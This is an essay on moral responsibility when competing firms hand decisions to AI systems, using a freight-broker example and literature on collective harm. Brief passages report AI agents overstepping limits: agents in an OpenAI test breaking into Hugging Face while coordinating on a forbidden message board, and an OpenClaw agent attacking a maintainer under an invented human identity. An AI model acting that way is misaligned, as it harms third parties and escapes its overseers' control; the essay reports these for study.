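### Revising the idea, and welcoming the gap

In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) later concluded that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective but worth repairing, and proposed replacing it with two concepts. An epistemic responsibility gap is a difficulty in finding out who is to blame. A control misalignment exists when control is not distributed as it should be. The haulier faces an epistemic gap if the manager was at fault for the profit margin but the haulier cannot find this out. There is a control misalignment if an engineer who has never met a haulier can change the system's settings, but the clerk who knows all the hauliers cannot. Both problems can exist even if Veluwenkamp is right that blame never goes missing. Keeping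 records could help with the first, and giving the clerk a veto could help with the second.

The new concepts apply better to a single broker than to the trade as a whole. We could know exactly who did what in all ten firms and still not know whom to blame for the closures. It is also unclear how control over a market should be distributed, since nobody ought to control all of it.

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, reaches the opposite conclusion from Matthias. He accepts that AI creates a serious challenge, but he thinks the trouble is an abundance of responsibility, with many people responsible for the same harm. On this view the haulier has many people to complain to, and she must decide where to start and how to stop each of them from blaming the others. This agrees with the NESS test, under which all ten brokers are causes of the closures, but Kiener's view also needs each of them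 to meet the knowledge condition.

Other philosophers doubt that there is a gap, or that one would be so bad. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that our ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to deal with new technology, and that we can even extend some of them to machines. Peter Königs, in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), argues that the usual reasons for thinking gaps would be a problem are weaker than people suppose. The chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a gap, and that a gap is not necessarily a problem.

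John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that some responsibility gaps are welcome. People sometimes have to choose between options that are all seriously wrong, such as which of two patients will get the only ventilator. Whoever chooses carries guilt, and it may be good to pass some of these choices to a machine. A broker's clerk with work for only one of two equally deserving hauliers faces a small version of this choice, and a machine might spare the clerk some guilt. But Danaher's argument concerns hard choices that somebody has to make, and nobody had to decide whether small hauliers as a group should go out of business. His argument also offers less to the hauliers than to the clerk, because they lose the chance to plead with a person.

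### What the machine adds to a human decision

A person decided to buy each of these systems, so does the machine make any difference to blame? Suppose the broker had instead hired a night manager, told him to protect the profit margin and left him alone. In March he drops the small hauliers. The director's decision to delegate is much the same, and so is the harm to the hauliers. But the haulier can now question the night manager. He had reasons, he could have considered what would happen to her, and he may deserve blame. When a system does his job, no person makes the decision to drop the hauliers.

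The director's own responsibility changes less than Matthias's argument suggests. She is as responsible for buying the system as she would have been for hiring the manager, and if she knew that either was likely to treat small firms badly, she is responsible for taking that risk. But she can ask the manager how he decides and correct him if she doesn't like the answer, whereas she may get no useful answer from the system or its supplier. Not knowing how the system decides can lessen her blame, but it can also add to it, because it gives her a reason to limit what the system may do without asking her.

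Delegation can shift blame even when everyone knows who delegated. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), the economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher had groups of four people play a game for money. The first player could give everyone 5 points, or give 9 each to himself and the second player and 1 each to the other two. He could also leave the choice to the second player. Afterwards, one of the two players who had no say could pay to reduce the others' earnings. When the first player chose the unequal split himself, the punishment fell mainly on him. When he delegated and the second player chose it, the punishment fell mainly on the second player, although the first gained just as much. The chance to avoid punishment was a strong motive for delegating.

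The experiment shows that blame can shift away from someone who chose to delegate and profited from it. But the second player was a person who made a free choice, so the experiment doesn't show that people would excuse a director because she had delegated to a machine.

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), by Nils Köbis and colleagues, covers 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the basic task, people rolled a die and earned more money for reporting higher numbers. About 95% of those who reported the result themselves were honest. Others had an AI system report for them. Among those who instructed it only by choosing a goal on a scale from accuracy to profit, between 12% and 16% were honest.

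An operations manager who sets a target margin and leaves the rest to the system is in a similar position, because he never has to write "drop the small firms". The experiment measured cheating, not blame, and the stakes were small. It suggests that machines can make people more willing to do harm that they would not do in person. That would be a drawback of delegation even though the participants were clearly fully to blame, since anyone who chose profit over accuracy when reporting a die roll knew what he was asking for. The manager's case is less clear, because there are many innocent reasons to want a high margin.

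### Approving more than anyone can read

A common remedy is to have a person approve each decision. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *The Responsibility Vacuum* that this stops working once AI agents produce decisions faster than people can understand them. They discuss software companies where agents write code and employees approve it. An employee has authority over a decision if the organisation recognises her as the person who makes it, and capacity if she can understand it well enough, in the time available, to take responsibility for it. A responsibility vacuum occurs when a decision goes ahead and no one person has both.

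Suppose a broker's system proposes 2,000 changes to contracts and prices a day, and a clerk must approve each one. She needs six minutes to understand a change properly, so she can review 80 in an eight-hour day. If she has to approve all 2,000, she has about 14 seconds for each. She will look at whatever she can take in quickly, such as a green tick showing that the change passed the automatic checks, and approve it. The record will list 2,000 approvals by a named person. The broker could hire 25 clerks to review the changes properly, but it would then lose the savings that led it to buy the system.

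Romanchuk and Bondar claim that beyond some ratio of decisions to capacity, review turns into a ritual rather than just getting worse. They also think automatic checks make this happen sooner, because each new tick gives the reviewer another reason not to look at the change itself. They offer no measurements and don't say where the threshold lies. The clerk could also read a random sample of 80 changes carefully, which might tell her a good deal about the other 1,920.

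Romanchuk and Bondar's argument depends on several conditions, including that the organisation cares more about speed than about careful review and that nobody is responsible for the decisions as a batch. Competition explains the preference for speed. Making one person responsible for the whole batch would be a remedy, and they recommend something like it. Even if nobody is responsible for the batch, the responsibility vacuum covers only the individual decisions. Somebody decided that one clerk would approve 2,000 changes a day, and that person may be to blame for what the clerk missed.

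Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, list 20 conditions under which nobody can be held to account for an AI system, drawing on a review of 15 publications and interviews with 27 AI professionals from technical, legal and social fields. They applied the list to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and found 17 of the 20 conditions. In one public incident, an OpenClaw agent attacked the maintainer of a software project after he rejected its code. The agent was using an invented human identity and nobody could identify the person who ran it, so the only party anyone could name was the agent, which could not be held to account.

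They describe such unaccountability as something no effort can overcome, but they mean only efforts that leave the arrangement of people, systems and institutions as it is. For OpenClaw, requiring agents to carry their operator's name might change a lot. They also applied their list to only one system, which they chose because it seemed a compelling example, so the 17 conditions are little evidence of how common the problem is.

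### Two problems at once

In *Uncovering the gap*, Llorca Albareda (2025) argues that the responsibility gap in AI is not a separate problem. Depending on what kind of agency we think AI has, it is either the problem of many hands or the question of whether a collective can be responsible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think AI makes the problem of many hands worse. Their example is a crash involving a partly automated car, where the inquiry may cover the driver, the manufacturer, two software companies, the other drivers whose data trained the system, a standards agency, the traffic regulator and the office that issued the driver's licence.

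This list arises because the machine can't bear blame itself, so an inquiry has to consider the people behind it. In the freight trade, competition makes the list ten times as long. If five people at each broker and its supplier could be indirectly to blame for how its system treats hauliers, an inquiry into the closures has fifty people to consider before it reaches the regulators.

Each problem also undermines the usual solution to the other. Thompson deals with many hands by asking who knew what and who could have acted, but with ten opaque systems, nobody may have known. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks deal with an unpredictable machine by tracing responsibility to whoever set it up without proper limits. With ten competitors, each of those people can say that tighter limits at their firm alone would have lost it business without saving a single haulier. That may or may not excuse them, but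 a lone operator could not make the same argument.

Competition also makes each system harder to explain. Matthias observed that as programmers lose influence over a learning machine, its environment gains influence. A broker's system responds mostly to what the other nine systems do. To explain why her system stopped offering season-long contracts, a director would have to explain her rivals' systems, which they keep secret. If all ten brokers had bought their systems from one software company, that company could have seen how its product behaved across the trade. It might have been able to foresee the closures when no broker could, so there would be someone to blame.

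In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, exchanging messages on a board they were not supposed to have. No person had ordered the attack, and it did not arise from market competition. Whether anyone at OpenAI was to blame is an open question that depends on how carefully the company had isolated the agents and what it should have expected of them.

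But there was little doubt about whom to ask. OpenAI established within days that its agents were probably responsible, and it published a technical report the following month. It also paused some of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). All the agents belonged to one company, which could examine their messages and shut them down. The haulier can question ten companies, but each could at best explain and switch off its own system while the other nine carried on as before.

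## Do "a rival would have done it" and "we had no choice" excuse anyone?

When the haulier questions the ten directors, each is likely to point to the other nine. She will hear that a rival would have done it, that the firm had no choice, that nobody could have foreseen the closures, and that everything was lawful and customers wanted it. Thompson sorts excuses by which of his two criteria for responsibility the speaker denies meeting. A director who says "a rival would have done it" denies causing the harm. One who says "we had no choice" or "we could not have foreseen it" denies acting freely or knowingly. One who appeals to the law and the customers denies neither, and instead claims to have done nothing wrong.

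Julie Guirado of the Center for Humane Technology, writing in Persuasion (2026), claims the leading AI companies share one motive: "If I don't build it, someone else will." She quotes no executive saying this, and she blames the companies' incentives more than their character.

### "A rival would have done it"

Suppose a director knows that her nine rivals will delegate whatever she does. The banks will stop lending and the small hauliers will close, and if she refuses, her own firm may close too. *When Is Inefficacy Objectionable?* (2020) considers cases like this, in which everyone else is certain to go ahead, and concludes that there is no point trying to cooperate with people who will not respond, and the fault lies with them.

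Thompson replies that if we accept this excuse for one person, we may have to accept it for everyone. The director's excuse is that other people would have been responsible for the same harm. But each of them can say the same about the rest, and then nobody is responsible. Thompson adds that the excuse is more common in organisations than in private life, because people there are easier to replace. Brokers are easy to replace too, since a customer with a load to move can ring another one.

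This reply will not persuade someone who already accepts that nobody is responsible, as Naumov and Tao's definition implies. It is more effective against a director who blames her rivals, because they can be at fault only if the excuse fails for them, and they are in the same position as she is. *When Is Inefficacy Objectionable?* is compatible with this point. Its example has one decent person among people bent on harm, and its concern is limited to harm that people cause together while each correctly follows the same moral theory. Ten directors who each delegate because the other nine will are much closer to the second situation.

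The excuse may also be false. With the brokers' original numbers, one refusal spares each of the other nine a loss of 1, whatever those nine do. Even when a rival would have done it, the rival would often have done it later. If the seventh broker had waited until after the banks' yearly review, and nobody had taken its place, the small hauliers would have had another year of loans.

A director might say instead that someone else would have done worse. According to Wikisum's *Thompson*, a set of old student notes, Thompson's 1980 article discusses Kurt Gerstein, a Nazi officer who stayed in his post so that nobody worse could take it. A broker might likewise say that it gives hauliers two weeks' notice when its rivals would give none. This is a justification, and the haulier can check it by comparing how the firms treated people.

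### Whether one firm makes a difference

Philosophers have long argued about a broader excuse, that no single act makes any difference to the harm. In 1975 Jonathan Glover imagined 100 bandits raiding a village where 100 people are about to eat 100 baked beans each. If each bandit takes one plate, he has plainly robbed somebody. If each takes one bean from every plate, the villagers go just as hungry, but none of them would notice what any one bandit took. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) explains the principle Glover drew from this, the Principle of Divisibility, which counts each act as a fraction of the total harm, so each bandit has still taken one lunch.

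If 40 small hauliers closed, dividing the harm in this way would make each of the ten brokers responsible for four closures. Glover's principle may not cover this case, because it concerns harm that builds up in steps too small to notice, and this harm begins when a seventh broker delegates. Equal shares might be a fair way to divide the cost of compensation, but Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that they are a poor guide to action. If five people save 25 lives when four could have done it, the method credits each of them with five lives. The fifth could then feel justified in joining the rescue instead of saving someone else who will otherwise die. The tenth broker's share is misleading in the same way, since she could not have prevented any of the four closures assigned to her.

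Derek Parfit proposed in 1984 that an act that harms nobody may still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. Nefsky asks in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* how we decide which acts belong to the set. A director can say that her delegation made no difference, so it was not part of the set. One answer, from Jan Willem Wieland and Rutger van Oeveren, is that people take part in a harm if they add to something that causes it in large enough amounts.

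In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) tests this answer on a good outcome. Two starving hikers reach a vending machine that sells granola bars for four dollars and gives no change. One passer-by has a five-dollar bill and another has a ten, which together buy three bars. A third has only a quarter, which would add to the money in the machine but buy nothing more. Nefsky sees no moral reason for her to put it in. If Nefsky is right, adding to the cause of a good outcome is not enough to give someone a moral reason to act.

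Kagan's own answer relies on probability. He imagines a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens after every 25th sale. A customer who doesn't know how many chickens have sold since the last order has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer, an average of one chicken per purchase. She should therefore decide as if buying a chicken harmed one chicken, although her purchase will probably make no difference.

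Similarly, a broker's delegation triggers the closures if exactly six of its nine rivals also delegate. If the rivals decide independently and are all equally likely to delegate, the director can estimate the harm she should expect to cause by delegating.

| Chance that each rival delegates | Chance that exactly six of nine do | Expected closures from her delegating, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 6.6 |
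| 90% | 4.5% | 1.8 |
| 99% | 0.008% | 0.003 |

Delegating is about as bad as closing six or seven hauliers herself if her rivals are undecided, but she can expect to do almost no harm if they are almost certain to delegate. So Kagan's argument defeats the excuse only when there is a real chance that her rivals will hold back, and the excuse gets stronger as competition gets fiercer. In the first version of the brokers' game, where delegating always gains 4, a director has good reason to expect all nine to delegate.

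Kagan also argues that even when a harm seems to build up smoothly, some step must make a difference. Nefsky disputed this in 2011, and Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, thinks she exposed serious shortcomings in his argument but did not show that its conclusion is wrong. The dispute matters more when thousands of firms across an economy adopt AI than when ten brokers each have a large share of one trade.

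Nefsky raises another objection in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, which applies even where there is a clear trigger. She compares Ms Lavish, who drives her SUV for fun most Sundays and wastes energy all week, with Ms Green, who lives frugally and occasionally drives to the woods to hike. One trip by each may produce the same emissions, and so the same expected harm, for the same benefit. If that harm makes Ms Lavish's drive wrong, Ms Green's is wrong too, which seems too strict. If it doesn't, Ms Lavish has done nothing wrong either.

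The same problem arises if we judge brokers one contract at a time. When a firm that has stopped offering season-long contracts gives a haulier a short one, it does the same thing on that occasion as a firm that offers one haulier a short contract in a bad month. Thompson's view that people can be responsible for patterns of decisions helps distinguish the two, because only the first firm's short contract reflects a policy.

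Christopher Kutz tries to explain how people can be accountable for a harm without having made a difference to it. On his account, as Nefsky describes it, anyone who intends to play a part in a joint project shares authorship of what the group does. If you and a friend are having a picnic and your friend crushes a flower bed with the blanket while you fetch the drinks, you owe the gardener some response, although less than your friend does. Kutz accepts that many harms involve no joint project, and the ten brokers had none.

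His idea might still give them a reason to join a project to save season-long contracts. But Nefsky doubts that a broker could take part in such a project if nothing it did could help. If expressing support is enough, the broker could sign an open letter about small hauliers and leave its pricing system unchanged.

Nefsky suggests that people often confuse two questions. One is why anyone should help to prevent a harm that still depends on what people do, when one person's help seems to make no difference. The other is whether it is wrong to take part in a harm that will happen anyway. Bernard Williams's chemist George faces the second question when he is offered a job in chemical weapons research that somebody else will take if he refuses. The first brokers have a weak excuse, because they delegated while the hauliers' future was still open. By the time the last broker delegated, it may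 have been too late to protect the hauliers. That broker might still have had a reason not to take part in the harm, but its own staff would have suffered if it had refused.

### "We had no choice"

Thompson thinks that when officials say they had no choice, they usually mean that they did not choose which options they had. He recalls Aristotle's sea captain, who must either throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain still makes a decision, and we can praise or blame him for it once we know what he could realistically have done. Thompson applies this to the officials who regulated deep-water drilling. Perhaps they had to let oil companies take greater risks, but they had the authority to demand more spending on safety in return.

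A director may likewise have had to buy an AI system to keep customers who wanted a quote at midnight. That doesn't mean she had to let the system replace season-long contracts with contracts lasting days, or drop hauliers without notice. Even if she did have to, the hauliers may still have a claim on her. Under an old rule of maritime law called general average, when a captain throws cargo overboard to save the ship and the other cargo, everyone whose property he saves must share the loss with the owner of the lost cargo. The owner gets most of his money back even though the captain did nothing wrong.

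Duress normally involves someone making a threat to get something done. Nobody threatened the director to make her delegate, and her rivals would have been pleased if she had refused. Courts that let people escape contracts made under economic duress do not count ordinary commercial pressure as duress. But pressure can excuse someone even if no person causes it, as when a hiker breaks into a cabin to survive a blizzard. So the threat of bankruptcy might sometimes excuse a broker.

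*Individual Responsibility for Collective Climate Change Harms* (Placani, 2024) sets out conditions from Elizabeth Cripps's work that help to identify when "we had no choice" excuses someone. One is that people could have avoided contributing to the harm without a comparable loss to themselves. A haulier who loses her business may lose her home as well. A broker that would only have earned less did not face a comparable loss, but one that would have closed and put thirty people out of work may have.

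Suppose that a broker can survive a loss of up to 7. A broker that keeps its telephones loses 1 for each rival that delegates, so it goes bankrupt only when eight or nine rivals have delegated. Only the last two brokers to delegate could therefore say that refusing would have bankrupted them at once. By then, seven others had already delegated, which was enough to close the small hauliers. The earlier brokers, whose decisions mattered more, would have lost money by refusing but survived for the time being.

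Those earlier brokers may say that they could see bankruptcy coming. This is a weaker excuse, because someone who foresees bankruptcy still has time to try to prevent it. A director who moved third could have talked to her lenders, used AI only for night quotes, or asked the government for a rule on contract lengths. If her firm had borrowed heavily to undercut its rivals, it was also partly to blame for having so little room to manoeuvre, just as the drunk man was to blame for having no control.

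Even an imminent threat of bankruptcy does not excuse every kind of harm. A restaurant about to close may not save money by serving spoiled meat. Market economies let firms fail, and a firm's claim to survive is weaker than a person's. Sometimes the pressure also comes from particular people. The fourth broker delegated because its lenders asked why its costs were higher than its rivals', so the haulier could reasonably ask the lenders what they had expected the broker to do.

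### Offering to stop if the others stop

A director who says she would return to season-long contracts if her rivals did could make that offer in public. Whether doing so reduces her blame depends partly on the offer's terms. An offer to stop if all nine others stop commits her to almost nothing, because a single refusal releases her.

She could make a more useful offer. If five brokers kept season-long contracts and five delegated, the first five would each end at −5, the same as if all ten had delegated. The banks would keep lending as long as at least four brokers kept such contracts, so the hauliers would survive. She could therefore offer to stop delegating if four others did, and be no worse off than she ended up. Offering to stop if three others did would leave her 1 worse off and still be enough to save the hauliers. A director who would not make even the first offer can hardly claim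 that only her rivals stood in the way.

The director would still gain by breaking an unenforced promise, so she would also have to agree to be bound by her offer. She could accept inspections and a penalty for breaking her word, or ask the government to impose the rule on everyone.

A sincere offer is some evidence that she would have preferred the hauliers to survive. In the second version of the game, where each broker would rather wait if the others did, the offer also makes it harder for her rivals to say that they expected everyone to delegate. But it does not excuse how she treats her own hauliers in the meantime. A firm could also make an offer that it expects others to refuse, then use their refusal to justify carrying on. The developers who spoke in 2026 of slowing down together face the same questions, including what each would do if only some of its rivals agreed.

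Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, gives a reason to think that keeping quiet can be a fault. She discusses serious harms that result from many uncoordinated acts, such as climate change and gentrification. In her view, people's main duty is to work toward creating institutions that can prevent such harm reliably and fairly. They also have a duty of restraint if the harm is imminent, but only when restraint could help prevent it. Other obligations can outweigh both duties.

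On this view, a broker may have had no duty to hold out alone but may still be to blame for never asking for a rule. Writing to a minister takes almost no effort, so "we had no choice" does not excuse a broker that failed to do it. It is harder to blame the broker that moved first for this, because nobody yet knew that the trade needed a rule.

### "We could not have foreseen it"

As in the case of the thirty dropped hauliers, Thompson asks only whether an executive should have expected the kind of mistake that occurred. If a drilling team has strong incentives to finish quickly, its managers should expect it to cut corners on safety. How much foresight we should demand depends partly on how much the outcome matters to society and how well the demand would deter carelessness. We can therefore expect more foresight from a company that sells pricing systems to a whole trade than from a broker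 that buys one.

A director's responsibility also depends on being able to foresee what other firms will do. Cripps's conditions require that people knew, or could reasonably have foreseen, that their acts would together cause harm, and that enough others were in a similar position. Placani gives the example of ten strangers on an underground train, each holding a strap, unaware that the straps are slowly tightening a rope around an innocent person's neck. Then they see this reflected in the window. Placani thinks that they should now let go if they can, and that this would still be true if there were a billion of them. The brokers were in a similar position once hauliers began to close. Giving up a pricing system is a far greater sacrifice than letting go of a strap, but a director who kept using one after that needed an excuse other than ignorance.

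Researchers had published warnings before then. Critch and Russell's production web includes freight companies, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas had modelled firms that automate too much. A director who signed in 2026 could not claim that nobody had thought of this. But a freight broker has little reason to read research on AI risk, and these papers do not mention season-long contracts or bank loans. Many published warnings also turn out to be wrong, and nobody can act on all of them.

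Warnings of this kind count more heavily against organisations with the time and expertise to follow the research, such as software suppliers, large lenders and trade associations. They count most heavily against the people who issue them. A company whose chief executive has said that competition pushes AI developers to move too fast cannot later claim that harm from moving too fast was unforeseeable, though it may not have foreseen the particular harm that occurred. We should also ask what the staff of silent companies knew, or companies could keep this excuse by saying nothing about the risks.

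Saying that a rival would have done it also weakens a director's claim of ignorance. If she was sure that all nine rivals would delegate, she had already foreseen that enough others were in her position. She might still not have known how the banks would react, so the two excuses do not strictly contradict each other. But the more certain she says she was about her rivals, the harder it is for her to claim that what happened to the trade surprised her.

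### "It was lawful, and customers wanted it"

The best case for this defence is that firms should compete within the law and legislators should decide what the law is. Nobody elected the director to weigh the interests of small hauliers against those of customers who want a quote at midnight, and she might weigh them badly. If elected legislators have considered a practice and allowed it, that is some evidence that it is acceptable. The fact that a practice is legal is weaker evidence when it is new and legislators have not considered it, and probably none of them had thought about ten pricing systems repricing against one another all day.

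A firm also cannot use the lack of a rule as an excuse if it worked to prevent one. According to Guirado, 27 US states enacted 73 laws on AI in 2025, while AI companies were funding political campaign groups to block state laws. If ten brokers had funded a campaign to block a rule on contract lengths, they could not then cite the lack of that rule in their defence.

Customers consent to less than it may seem. A customer who accepts an overnight quote agrees to the price and, if the broker has told her, to having a machine set it. She then can't complain much if a clerk would have given her a slightly better price. But she can accept risks only for herself, not for the hauliers. She was choosing a broker for one load, and nobody asked her whether she would give up season-long contracts across the trade in return for faster quotes.

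Her choice is open to the same questions as the director's. Katz, writing about consumers, argues that a purchase contributes causally to a harm even when so many other people are buying that the one purchase makes no difference, which fits the NESS test's result for the brokers. If Katz is right, "customers wanted it" may show that some customers contributed too, but it doesn't show that any broker did not.

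A haulier who signs a three-day contract because nobody offers a longer one has chosen from a poor range of options, which is what the director says about herself. If commercial pressure excuses her choice, it also weakens the haulier's consent, so a broker can't consistently accept her excuse and still say that the hauliers agreed to their terms and can't complain.

The customers' wishes matter in judging whether the change was worth its costs. Faster quotes are a real benefit, and so are lower prices, if there were any. But the people who benefited could have paid something towards the hauliers' losses.

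### What people do when no one is decisive

Economists have tested whether people behave worse in markets, or in groups where no single choice seems to settle the outcome. In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people €10 if they let a laboratory mouse be killed. The mice were surplus animals that would normally have been killed, and the experimenters kept alive those that participants spared. When people decided alone, 46% took the money.

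Other participants played sellers. Each had a mouse in their care and could bargain with buyers over how to share €20. If they struck a deal, the mouse died. About 72% of sellers who bargained with a single buyer were willing to trade for €10 or less, as were about 76% in larger markets of nine sellers and seven buyers. A seller in a large market could save her mouse by refusing, but the buyer might then buy from someone else.

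The market may not have caused the difference. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir repeated the experiment for *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2023) and found the same pattern. But people in the markets had made the choice repeatedly, while those deciding alone had made it only once. When people repeated the choice without a market, their behaviour worsened too, and the researchers concluded that repetition, not the market, was responsible. Freight brokers also make the same decision over and over, so this finding does not make competition in their trade look less harmful.

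Falk, Szech and Thomas Neuber examined the feeling of not being decisive more directly in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020). Some participants decided alone whether to take money and let one mouse die. Others decided simultaneously in groups of eight, and if even one member chose to kill, all eight mice died. A significantly larger share chose to kill in the groups, and a main reason was people's beliefs about whether their own choice would matter. The effect appeared again in a version that used charity instead of mice, and it grew when participants repeated the experiment.

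The people in the groups may not have been reasoning badly. If the other seven members of a group behaved like the people who decided alone in 2013, all seven would refuse only about 1 time in 75. Because a refusal saves the eight mice only in that case, it would save about a tenth of a mouse on average, compared with a whole mouse for someone deciding alone. By Kagan's reasoning, the participants had much less reason to refuse, and some of them seem to have recognized this.

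Christoph Huber and colleagues tested the effect of competition on a much larger scale in *Competition and Moral Behavior* (2023). They invited research teams to design experiments, received 95 designs and ran 45 of them, chosen at random, online with 18,123 participants. Overall, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. The results varied so much between designs that Huber and colleagues warned against relying on any single experiment, and that warning also applies to the mouse experiment.

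These studies measure how people behave, which does not settle whether their excuses are sound. None of the participants risked bankruptcy, so the results are little help in judging the plea of having no choice. But they are relevant to Thompson's point that the standards for excuses should take deterrence into account. If people do harm more readily when they think someone else will do it anyway, a society that accepts this excuse in advance can expect more harm. That is a reason to reject the excuse as a general policy, although doing so may be unfair to the tenth broker, who could no longer have saved anyone.

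## Who could be held answerable?

Even a director with a good excuse may owe the haulier who lost her three-lorry firm an explanation and some help, because being answerable does not depend on being to blame. So she can ask everyone who had a part in the closures what they could have done, what they knew, and whether they can explain themselves and make amends, though few of them have good answers to all three questions.

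### Executives and engineers

A director could have set a minimum notice period in her firm's system, and the engineer could have supplied the system with human approval switched on. Neither could have lengthened contracts across the trade. The engineer knew the system and the clerk knew the hauliers, but neither knew both. These people can explain their decisions better than anyone else, but they can do little to make amends, because a manager's salary would cover little of what 40 closed businesses lost.

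In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) says that someone can bear part of the responsibility for what an organisation does by knowingly and voluntarily carrying out its decisions, authorising them, or designing the organisation. Those who authorise include shareholders, so the haulier could also ask a broker's owners what return they had demanded.

Thompson thinks that the commission Congress set up after the attacks of 11 September 2001 weakened its recommendations by deliberately going straight to reform without blaming individuals. One of its co-chairs later said that a list of culprits would have broken up the commission. The commission blamed a "failure of imagination" and complained that "information was not shared", but its report often left unclear who had failed to share it, so readers could not tell which posts needed to change.

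An inquiry into the thirty hauliers dropped in a week could go wrong in the same way if it found only "poor communication", because the clerk's warning did reach the operations manager, who did not change the profit margin. Even an inquiry that punished nobody would need to establish this to tell whether the manager made a bad decision or whether anybody in his job, with his targets, would have done the same.

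### A verdict that no member accepts

List argues that we can hold an organisation itself responsible if it meets the same three conditions as a person, which are moral agency, access to the relevant information and control over its choices. A brokerage can meet all three. Its board can discuss whether it is wrong to drop hauliers without notice, and the company has a record of every contract and could have bought a different system.

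A sceptic may reply that the firm's responsibility is just the sum of its members' responsibility. List and Philip Pettit answer with a puzzle about voting. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. He is liable only if he did the act in question, the contract prohibited it, and the contract was valid.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
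| He did it | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The contract prohibited it | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The contract was valid | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| He is liable | No | No | No | No |

If the court votes on the three points and derives its verdict from them, it finds the defendant liable, although all three judges think he isn't. If it votes only on the verdict, it clears him, which conflicts with what a majority believes about each point. List notes that any group voting on several logically connected questions can face this problem. To remain consistent, it must sometimes adopt a view that most of its members reject.

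The broker's board of three reached this position by voting point by point to hand over the contracts. This can happen even more easily when a firm makes its decisions months apart. The board might accept in January that the system is accurate, in April that staff can override it, and in July that hauliers will put up with it, and so commit itself to a plan that no director would have proposed. Each director could then truthfully tell the haulier that he had not favoured the plan. Braham and van Hees would reply that each could have voted against all three points, and that may well make the directors partly responsible. But the reasons for the plan are still the firm's, and the haulier has to ask the firm for them.

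List describes what can happen when courts look only for individuals to hold responsible. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank after leaving Zeebrugge in 1987, and almost 200 people died. An official inquiry found the company sloppy from top to bottom, but no court found anybody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the deaths. He suggests requiring powerful organisations to show, before they are licensed to operate, that they have procedures for judging their own conduct and acting on the result. Under such a rule, a broker would have to say who in the firm hears complaints about its pricing system and has the power to change that system.

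He also warns against concluding that a firm deserves blame just because no one else does. The firm has to meet the three conditions first.

Firms can make amends more easily than their staff, since they have assets and can outlast the people who made the decisions. List also argues that a company has rights only where giving it rights serves people, because it has no experiences of its own. If he is right, a broker that says it cannot afford to compensate anyone has to point to the staff and customers who would suffer. But each firm can answer only for its own contracts, and none can explain or restore the whole trade.

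### The suppliers behind the brokers

A few companies develop the most capable AI models, and many software firms build products on them. Ten brokers with ten different systems may therefore all depend on two or three developers.

A software supplier can have power that no single broker has. The small hauliers survive if four of the ten brokers offer season-long contracts, so a firm that supplied four brokers could have saved the hauliers by building such contracts into its product. On Naumov and Tao's definition, that firm would be responsible for the closures if its customers could not leave. But a broker that lost money on season-long contracts would look for other software, so the supplier keeps this power only while switching costs more than staying. The model developer may be harder to replace, but it is further from the hauliers and may not know that its model is used to price freight.

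The software firm could also have seen that its four customers' contracts were getting shorter at the same time. If it had promised to keep each customer's data separate, it could plead ignorance, though it could have asked the customers for permission to study the trade.

The suppliers' profits matter most in deciding who should make amends. Every broker ended at −5, while the companies that sold the systems were paid ten times. Hormio reports an argument by the philosopher Stephanie Collins that the largest fossil-fuel producers owe something because they profited when states unjustly failed to regulate them. By the same reasoning, the suppliers might owe the hauliers a contribution even if they were not at fault. This will not persuade anyone who thinks the government was entitled to leave contract lengths to the market.

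### A duty to organise

The ten brokers could easily have saved the hauliers by acting together, but they had no way of making a joint decision. Virginia Held thought that the strangers who left a man under a collapsed building could be responsible for failing to organise. She also thought that if a random collection of people is responsible, every member is responsible, though perhaps to different degrees. She argued that this does not follow for an organised group, because having a method of making decisions makes it more than a list of its members.

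Schmid (2016), in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, objects with a case adapted from hers. A bully is beating someone in a nearly empty underground carriage. Any two of the other passengers could stop him, but one alone would only get hurt. One woman calls the police and begs the others to help her, and they look away. She belongs to a group that has failed, but she has done nothing wrong. So the group's responsibility cannot simply pass to every member.

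Schmid holds that the passengers are responsible together if they were aware, as a group, that the failure was theirs. The blame then falls on those who refused to help, because they kept the group from acting. The brokers probably lacked this awareness, since they had never discussed the hauliers. One frank conversation at a trade dinner might have created it.

Schmid also discusses an example by Sara Rachel Chant that is closer to the brokers' situation. Three gunmen hold one another at gunpoint while a child nearby is dying of thirst. They have enough water between them to save the child, but none can safely lower his gun. Chant thinks they are responsible for the death together, although none is responsible alone. Schmid replies that we still need to know what makes the failure theirs, and his answer is that they chose to threaten one another. This is harder to say of the brokers, because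 competing for customers is not wrong in the way that threatening to shoot people is.

In *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013), Collins avoids the question of whether an unstructured group can be to blame. She argues that only a group with enough structure to act can have a duty to act, and that no individual can have a duty to do what only a group could do. Each individual can instead have a "collectivisation duty", a duty to take steps towards forming a body that can act. Once that body exists, it has the duty to prevent the harm.

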